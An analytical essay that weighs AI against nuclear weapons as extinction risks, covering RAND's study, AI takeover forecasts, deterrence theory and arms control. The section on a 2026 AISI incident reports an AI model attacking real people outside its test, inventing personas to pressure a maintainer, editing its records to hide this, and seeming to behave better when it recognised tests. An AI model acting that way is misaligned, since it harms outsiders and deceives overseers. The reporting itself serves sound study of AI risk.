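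Persistence may matter most for extinction. Luisa Rodriguez's example of 800 scattered groups of survivors shows why. Suppose that something is hunting them, and that each group has a 90% chance of escaping in any given year, independently of the others. A group's chance of lasting 50 years is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

On average, about four of the 800 groups would still be alive, and the chance that all 800 were dead would be under 2%. After 100 years, that chance would be about 98%. The hunter misses nine groups out of ten every year, but it never stops. The example leaves out new groups that the survivors might form, and it assumes that the hunter wants to find the groups.

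The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox shows how much a deliberate search can add. By the late 1960s, mass vaccination had eliminated the disease in many countries but kept failing in others. Health workers then searched for each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign to eradicate polio, however, began in 1988 and still had not succeeded more than 35 years later. People would be harder to find than a virus because they would hide on purpose.

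The skeptics in the 2022 forecasting tournament doubted that an AI would spend resources on hunting down remote survivors, and an AI can have aims without having that one. But it might still kill them by continuing to expand its mines, factories and power plants. People have driven many species extinct by clearing their habitat, without tracking down the last individuals or even noticing them. Vitalik Buterin's remark about Mars depends on either that sort of growth or a deliberate hunt.

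Aims can also reduce the danger. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight, but an agent can change its mind, accept a bargain or refuse an order. An AI system that cared about human life might decline to take part in an attack that a simple machine would carry out. The argument that AI is worse because it has aims therefore assumes a substantial chance that those aims will be bad.

### States already have aims

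One view is that comparing AI with a warhead is unfair, and that AI should be compared with a nuclear-armed state instead. Nobody is very afraid of a warhead with no government behind it. The United States or Russia, together with its arsenal, is already an agent in the sense above. It can start a war, get around an enemy's defenses and keep fighting for years. States have also hunted survivors, as Nazi Germany did when it searched occupied Europe for Jews in hiding, up to its defeat.

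The objection seems right about the chance of a disaster. The bomb's lack of aims makes no difference to the people of a bombed city if the government that dropped it had aims. Nuclear-armed states also already exist, and some of them have aims that conflict.

The objection is weaker when applied to extinction. Even the worst exterminations in history spared the people who carried them out, and no government has wanted to kill everyone, including its own citizens. The people who make up a state also need food, fuel and orders, and a nuclear war would disrupt all three. After an all-out war, neither Washington nor Moscow could send troops to search New Zealand for survivors.

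AI would have the same weakness as long as it depended on people. Data centers need power stations, spare parts and technicians, and an AI system that killed everyone who maintained them would soon stop working. The reply to the objection therefore works only for an AI that could run an industrial economy by itself, which no current system can do.

### A launch order from the dead

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. The journalist David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The leadership could switch Perimeter on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the leadership had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles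 below. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the bunker.

Perimeter could have carried out a decision after everyone with the authority to revoke it was dead, although the officers could still have declined to fire. So a nuclear arsenal can go on doing harm without a living commander, even if its machinery is not intelligent. But Perimeter could only follow plans that people had made in advance. If the rockets had failed, it could not have devised another way to carry out the decision.

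In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn described a "Doomsday Machine" that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy crossed a fixed line. Kahn thought that nobody should build one, partly because nobody could control it. The machine would have no aims of its own, so a weapon does not need aims to cause human extinction. Aims can, however, make up for a lack of destructive power. No weapon in today's arsenals would kill everyone at once, but an agent trying to kill everyone would not need such a weapon if it could try repeatedly.

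### Will AI stay a tool?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that people can and should keep AI as a tool. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They object to treating AI as a separate species, as Buterin comes close to doing when he calls it a new type of mind.

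Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that intelligence is not the same as power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI system gains power when people connect it to money, machinery or weapons, which they can refuse to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to hand over control gradually, as systems prove reliable at smaller jobs, so a system that deceived its users would probably be exposed long before anyone gave it much control. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind the more careful Waymo. They would keep control largely through ordinary engineering, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

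Their position doesn't depend on AI staying weak, but they doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at some of the tasks a takeover would require, including persuading others to act against their own interests.

Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* calls the analogy between AI and the sudden effects of a nuclear launch misleadingly simple, and warns that it could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Its subtitle likens AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. If that is the better comparison, the harm could build up indirectly, and there might be no hostile agent to stop.

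People who fear a takeover have two good replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. First, companies have a strong incentive to give AI agents more freedom, because an agent that needs constant approval saves less work. Unsafe cars failed in the market because crashes are easy to see, but an AI system that hides its failures well may not. Second, customers such as hospitals and banks adopt AI gradually, but an AI company can give a new model broad access to its own computers as soon as training ends, years before a hospital would trust it with anything.

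Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is a reason for stricter controls inside AI companies. The dispute is then about whether such controls will hold against systems more capable than the people running them. The success of earlier controls on simpler machines is limited evidence that they will.

### RAND's study

In 2025 a team at RAND, a research organization known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy, examined how an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone,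 not whether it would try, and they did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

The team considered nuclear war, engineered disease and changes to the climate. It concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough to cause extinction, even if an AI gained control of all 12,000 or so warheads and aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn. This result helps compare the two threats because some people survive even when the arsenal has a hostile and competent operator. To cause extinction, an AI would need other weapons or would have to kill the survivors afterward.

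The team was more worried about disease. Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species, and even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave far more than that. But the team thought it was probably possible to design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread them around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. The AI would have to infect them or kill them some other way, so causing extinction through disease would depend heavily on seeking out survivors.

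The team found that speeding up ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would make all of Earth uninhabitable for people.

That amount looks too low. Sulfur hexafluoride is one of the strongest greenhouse gases known, and it takes about 26 million tonnes to raise its concentration in the air by one part per billion, which traps about 0.57 watts per square meter. For 300 million tonnes:

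300 ÷ 26 × 0.57 ≈ 6.6 watts per square meter

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square meter and is expected to cause about 3°C of warming in the long run. The gas would therefore add about 5°C. That would be a catastrophe, but about 50 million years ago the Earth was at least 10°C warmer than before industrialization, and mammals lived in the Arctic. A larger quantity could still do what Vermeer describes, so if this is a mistake, its main effect is that an AI would have to keep producing the gas for longer without being stopped.

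RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without people. Vermeer thinks none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he considers it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

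This is less reassuring if the four requirements tend to arise together. If each independently had an even chance of arising, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But a system clever enough to run factories without people would probably be good at persuasion too, and such links could bring the chance much closer to 50%. The objective is the requirement least likely to follow from the others, because being able to kill everyone doesn't give an AI a reason to want to.

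The RAND study also considers only three means of causing extinction, and a superintelligence could use others. Critics have replied that conquerors seldom begin by killing everybody. German bombers killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, and the Dutch army, defending a country of about nine million, surrendered the next day. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked over anything else, and people could no longer organize to stop it. It would also have much less need to hide its actions, which RAND treats as a requirement.

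Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but is not absurd. This differs considerably from the original hypothesis, because his team found two routes to extinction that it could not rule out. He opposes shutting down AI development over such an uncertain danger, and favors fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety.

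### AI acting on its own in 2026

RAND assumed hostile aims. The best public evidence on whether AI systems act against their makers' wishes comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times in July 2026, using several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, out of that model's 43 runs. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

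In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had made this easier by deliberately leaving internet access open, switching off the filters that normally block hacking, and giving no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible within the intended limits. The model did not break out of its test environment, and the public could not buy it in that configuration, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

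Narayanan and Kapoor could find some support here, because ordinary good practice stopped the attack. A reviewer was careful, and a member of the public opened the suspicious code only in an isolated environment. But AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

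The model had often described the maintainer as a character in the exercise, so it may simply have been confused. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue. When they asked it separately, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly after about four edits that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still kept attacking in every run they observed. When they added a section that explicitly ruled out an attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

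The model's clearly invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that the target was fake, which allowed it to continue. Confusion alone does not explain this pattern well, and Järviniemi and colleagues call it a form of "motivated reasoning". They think the model's motive was probably to finish the task, though they describe their evidence as indirect. In another 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The second figure is harder to interpret because GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

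The incident is therefore good evidence for two of the four abilities. An agent started something harmful without any human deciding to attack, and it changed its approach when people resisted. The incident is weak evidence that AI systems have lasting aims, because AISI had given every agent the same task. One agent did leave public messages offering to collaborate with others on the challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, which looks a little like an aim outliving the agent that had it. Nothing in the incident suggests that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt people as an end in itself, or that it would have pursued the maintainer once the challenge was over.

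### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano thinks worse is coming soon. He helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so his alarm is a change of mind.

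In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Toby Ord estimated the risk from misaligned AI at one in ten over a century. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year alone looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, largely because he expects AI to speed up its own development.

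These are estimates of takeover, not extinction. Christiano means a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, either during the takeover or afterward if people could not keep the environment habitable. Even if everyone lived, he said, a takeover would end human self-determination.

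Christiano thinks bad aims would come from training, because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that he used the AISI incident as an example of models learning to game their grading, so his warning and the incident are not independent evidence. His forecast also requires much that the incident did not show, including aims that persist from one task to the next and the ability to hold power against organized resistance. He expects both because he thinks AI will soon be much more capable. He could be right, but nobody has observed either in a deployed system.

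More testing may not settle the matter, because a model with lasting aims of its own would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's later models rarely or never attacked outsiders, but those models were also much better than Mythos 5 at recognizing alignment tests. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

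## What does the record since 1945 show about deterrence and arms control?

A nuclear weapon does nothing until people use it, and no one has used one in war since Nagasaki. People who rank AI first often cite this record in support, because states have had 81 years of practice at restraining nuclear weapons and hardly any at restraining AI. Scholars still disagree about why there was no nuclear attack in those years, and how reassuring the record is depends on the reason.

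### How deterrence works

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening an unacceptable response. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive the attack to carry it out. Strategists call this ability to retaliate *second-strike capability*, and states get it by putting missiles in hardened silos, on trucks and above all on submarines, which are very hard to find. When two enemies both have it, each can destroy the other no matter who fires first, a situation called *mutual assured destruction*.

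A second strike doesn't need many weapons. SIPRI (2026) estimates that Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads in January 2026. A surprise attack that destroyed 95% of them would leave about 90. A single 800-kiloton warhead, the most common size on Russia's long-range missiles, could kill up to 2 million people if it exploded over New York, according to an estimate cited by 80,000 Hours. It is hard to think of anything an American president could gain from a first strike that would justify retaliation with 90 such warheads.

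Second-strike capability also makes a crisis less dangerous. Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability *q* that the enemy is about to attack. Call the damage from an enemy first strike 100, and the damage from the enemy's retaliation, if the leader strikes first, *R*. Striking first looks better than waiting when:

*q* × 100 > *R*

If the enemy's weapons are well hidden, *R* is close to 100, and striking first makes sense only to a leader who is practically certain that an attack is coming. If a surprise attack could destroy most of those weapons and cut *R* to 30, striking first would make sense to a leader who thought the chance of an attack was just over 30%. Each side knows that the other can make the same calculation, so each side's suspicion increases the other's. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

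Some arms control treaties limit defenses because a missile shield can make striking first more attractive. A shield that could stop 90 missiles but not 1,800 is of little use to a country that is attacked first, but very useful to one that plans to strike first and then face only the missiles that survive. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defenses against long-range missiles. The United States left that treaty in 2002 and is now planning a missile-defense system called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI.

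The theory assumes that leaders weigh consequences sensibly and want their countries to survive. A ruler who expects to lose power or be killed anyway may not care much about retaliation. It also assumes that leaders know whether an attack is under way. Warning systems sometimes report missiles that don't exist, and a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A state also has to know whom to retaliate against. A bomb hidden in a shipping container doesn't leave a track the way a missile from a silo does, and a terrorist group might have no territory to threaten. 80,000 Hours thinks such a group is unlikely to get a bomb unless a state supplies one.

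Matt Korda, a nuclear researcher at SIPRI, says that in nuclear-armed states that are becoming more authoritarian, we can no longer assume that leaders will receive accurate data in a crisis or "act rationally during periods of heightened tension".

### The case for optimism

One reason for optimism is that no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The United States fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam without using them, and the Soviet Union did the same in Afghanistan. Another reason is that the world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than 80% since 1986, from about 70,000 to about 12,000.

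Far fewer states have the bomb than people once expected. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory. Sweden, Brazil, Argentina, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned programs or serious plans.

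The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) turned this restraint into law. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Five states that already had the bomb promised to pursue disarmament, and the rest promised never to acquire it. In return, the rest could have civilian nuclear power, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

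A 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all other nuclear tests, but it has never taken effect because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Still, since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon.

Washington and Moscow also limited each other's arsenals, starting in 1972. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. New START, which took effect in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each to make up to 18 inspections a year. (SIPRI's counts of deployed warheads are higher because the treaty counted a bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.)

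It is hard to tell how much of this the treaties caused. Many of the NPT's members never wanted a bomb or couldn't have built one, and American pressure probably did more than the treaty to stop South Korea and Taiwan from building one. The biggest cuts came as the cold war ended, and some were made without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Treaties did give each side a reliable count of the other's long-range forces, which made it safer to cut.

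### What 81 quiet years can prove

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for estimating the risk of something that has never happened. If *n* years pass without an event, and the risk is the same every year, we can be 95% confident that the annual risk is below about 3/*n*. For 81 years:

3 ÷ 81 ≈ 3.7%

The 3 comes from finding the highest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. Solving (1 − *p*)⁸¹ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3.6%, so the shortcut is close enough.

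That is an upper limit. Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century, gives a single best estimate instead. It assumes that before the first year every possible level of risk was equally likely. After *n* years with no event, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2):

1 ÷ 83 ≈ 1.2%

Small annual risks add up over a lifetime:

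| Annual risk of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without any | Chance of at least one use in the next 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | 7% |
| 1.2% | 38% | 60% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 94% |

The 60% figure is too high because it holds the annual risk at 1.2%, while under Laplace's rule each further year without nuclear use would lower the estimate slightly. With that adjustment, the chance of another 75 years without nuclear use is 82/157, or 52%, so the chance of at least one use is 48%.

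As the middle column of the table shows, 81 years without a nuclear war is only about two and a half times as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1.2%. Someone who thought in 1945 that the two rates were equally plausible should now put about 71% on the lower one, which is far from proof that deterrence works.

The risk also varied across the 81 years. Most of the danger probably fell within a few weeks of a few bad years, and nobody could have retaliated against the United States with nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Starting the count in 1949 raises the upper limit only to 3.9%. 80,000 Hours collected published estimates, mostly from forecasters and expert surveys, that range from 0.28% to 2.21% a year for nuclear attacks or wars of various sizes. Laplace's crude figure is well within this range.

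All of these are risks of nuclear use, which could mean one small bomb on a battlefield. The low estimates of *extinction* risk don't depend on them much, so a person can think deterrence is failing badly and still believe that nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone. Vasco Grilo's very low figure already assumes a 1.31% annual chance of nuclear use, slightly higher than Laplace's rule suggests. Raising that to 3.7% would less than triple the first of his two estimates.

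### Could survivors be misreading the record?

If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be alive to study the record. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 1% annual risk of such a war, about 443 would still have people after 81 years. At an annual risk of 0.01%, about 992 would. Historians in every surviving world would see the same 81 years without extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this problem the *anthropic shadow* in 2010 and concluded that survivors will tend to underestimate the risks that could have killed them.

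The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued against this view in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). One natural objection is that safer worlds are more likely to survive, so a person who finds that their world has survived has some reason to think it is a safe one.

The dispute matters less for nuclear weapons than it seems to. Studies of famine and refuges suggest that most nuclear wars would leave a great many survivors. They would have recorded a war in 1962 that killed a tenth of humanity, so the absence of such a war from the record is real evidence. The shadow covers only the rare wars that would have left nobody, and we can learn least about those from 81 years of history. Near misses, incidents that could have led to nuclear use but did not, are also visible to survivors, so they are a useful second source of evidence.

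### October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and invade. Kennedy instead announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and the United States put its bombers and missiles on their highest alert short of war. Neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew that the Soviet forces in Cuba already had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons, which they could have used against an invading army.

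The worst day of the Cuban missile crisis was 27 October 1962. A Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Another U-2 got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace, where fighters tried to intercept it. In the Atlantic, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

The Soviet submarine B-59 was hot, short of air and out of touch with Moscow. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might have started and wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, refused to agree, and the submarine surfaced and went home. 80,000 Hours notes that Arkhipov was on board by chance. The best-known account relies largely on one crew member, Vadim Orlov, who gave it decades later. Some other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky came so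 close to firing.

The next day Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In exchange, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even".

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev acted roughly in line with deterrence theory. Both were terrified of a nuclear war and gave up things they wanted in order to avoid one. But neither knew what was happening on the Soviet submarine B-59, or could control it.

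### The night of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. US-Soviet relations were very poor. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and some Soviet leaders seriously feared a surprise attack.

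Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them the alarm was false, though he wasn't certain. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

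Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe the alarm and political leaders would have had to order a launch, probably after waiting to see whether radar confirmed the missiles. The popular claim that he saved the world therefore goes too far. But the leaders would have had only a few minutes to decide, after a warning from their own officer, at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War.

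Petrov's warning system failed, and he made up for it. On B-59 the equipment was working, but an officer who could not get information nearly drew the wrong conclusion from very little evidence. Another false alarm occurred in January 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American Trident missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the message had not reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin decided not to retaliate.

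### Deterrence or luck?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave deterrence most of the credit. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that even reckless governments become careful when a mistake could destroy them, and that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might therefore make the world more peaceful. He thought even a small chance of losing a few cities was enough to deter a leader.

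Scott Sagan of Stanford replied that large organizations, not leaders, operate the weapons, and that these organizations have their own routines, rivalries and accidents. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he went through the records of the American forces, which many people considered the best-run in the world, and found a series of mishaps during the Cuban missile crisis alone. On 25 October a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring error caused the alarm to sound as the order to take off, and pilots were starting nuclear-armed fighters when an officer stopped them.

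Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. Somebody had been running a tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. The Air Force had pointed that radar at Cuba a few days earlier as an extra precaution. Sagan concluded that adding safeguards can add new ways for things to go wrong.

Benoît Pelopidas, who runs a nuclear research program at Sciences Po in Paris, argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that scholars and officials are overconfident because they credit good management even in cases where it failed and nuclear war was avoided anyway. Governments also keep many records secret, so the list of known near misses is probably incomplete. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, later said of the Cuban missile crisis, "It was luck that prevented nuclear war."

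How much luck we needed depends on how close the near misses really were. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), which Pelopidas wrote with Patricia Lewis and others, describes 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. If each had independently had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of getting through all 13 would be:

(2/3)¹³ ≈ 0.5%

If each incident had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be 88%. Either most of the incidents were much less dangerous than Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis was, or the world has been extraordinarily lucky. The first explanation seems far more likely for a typical false alarm, where several people in a row would have to make the same mistake to start a war. The Cuban missile crisis could still have been as dangerous as Kennedy thought, because getting through one crisis with even odds of war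 would not be improbable.

A third explanation is that people came to see nuclear weapons as morally off limits. Nina Tannenwald called this the nuclear taboo. It helps explain why the United States didn't use them on enemies such as North Vietnam, which had no bomb of its own to retaliate with. (Fear of what the Soviet Union or China might do also played a part.)

Deterrence and luck may both have helped prevent nuclear war. Petrov reasoned from deterrence when he doubted the warning of five missiles, because a real American attack would have had to be large enough to destroy the Soviet second strike. But it was luck that a skeptical officer was on duty that night and that Arkhipov was aboard B-59. Fear of retaliation seems to be a good explanation for why leaders have looked for a way out of every crisis so far, but a much weaker one for why nobody under their command started a war before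 they found it. That makes an annual risk far below 0.1% hard to defend, whether or not one agrees with Waltz.

The most recent serious test of deterrence came in May 2025, when India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI thinks probably have nuclear-related roles. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Waltz's supporters can cite that restraint, but the attacks fit their theory less well, because it implies that a nuclear-armed state should be very reluctant to bomb another's nuclear forces at all.

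### After New START

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points out. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits while the two sides worked out a successor. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Donald Trump turned the offer down, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Just after the treaty lapsed, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months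 while talks went on. In December there were still no negotiations.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons together for the first time in an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, called this useful but badly inadequate. In 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five have held a formal dialogue since 2010, with no tangible results. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate.

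The end of the treaty has not yet led to a visible surge in warheads. Of the roughly 130 usable warheads added in the year before it expired, Russia added 91, China 20, India and North Korea 10 each, and the United States none, according to SIPRI's country figures. But Russia and the United States could both add warheads fairly quickly to missiles they already have, and each now has to guess what the other is doing.

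### China's build-up

China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. By January 2026 it had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields in the north, and it could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Even with 1,000 warheads, it would have only about a quarter of the Russian or American stockpile.

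According to deterrence theory, a small arsenal is vulnerable to a surprise attack, so a larger one could make China more confident that it could retaliate and calmer in a crisis. But American strategists who want enough weapons to deter Russia and China at once are arguing for a bigger US force. If the United States builds one, Russia will probably expand its own.

Silos also put their owner under pressure to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, because the enemy knows where they are. SIPRI thinks that China and India may now occasionally keep a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime, which neither used to do. If more countries come to rely on quick launches, more officers will have to judge, as Petrov did, whether a warning is real.

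### The NPT and the war on Iran

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five recognized nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Most other states kept the draft's call to ratify the test ban, despite American objections.

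The nuclear test ban needs support because Trump has told the Pentagon to restart testing, and the United States has accused both China and Russia of secret tests.

Iran is the hardest case for the treaty because it is a member. American and Israeli strikes in June 2025 badly damaged its nuclear sites, and a second war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A memorandum ended that war in June 2026. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that IAEA inspectors have not been allowed into the bombed sites since the first war. They also can't verify what happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade and enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is.

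In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against the move and can veto any action by the council, so the Arms Control Association expects none (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Talks have stalled. In November Trump said that the United States didn't need a deal with Iran and told Vice President JD Vance to focus on domestic matters, according to the association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

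Iran may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider it, China's Xinhua agency reported (Diao and Shadati, 2026, *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*). Later that month the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said parliament would quickly pass the necessary law once the leadership decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). These statements could be bargaining. But VCDNP (2026), a research center in Vienna, thinks the war may have made Iran's leaders more determined to get a bomb in the long run, even though it set back their ability to build one.

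Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) warns that other governments may conclude that only nuclear weapons keep a country safe, since Iraq, Libya, Ukraine and Iran had none when they were attacked, while North Korea has them and has not been attacked. Iran was also negotiating both times it was bombed. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said his country would want a bomb if Iran got one, and support for having their own nuclear weapons seems to be growing in South Korea, Poland and Turkey.

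George Perkovich, a longtime analyst of nuclear policy, thinks this lesson is too simple. In *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026), he points out that Libya couldn't make a bomb, that Ukraine couldn't realistically have kept the Soviet weapons, and that North Korea could threaten Seoul with ordinary artillery while it built its nuclear weapons. For an enemy of the United States or Israel, he argues, the clearer lesson of Iran is that trying to get a bomb leads to sanctions, sabotage and eventually bombing. American allies are in a different position because they fear that Washington won't defend them.

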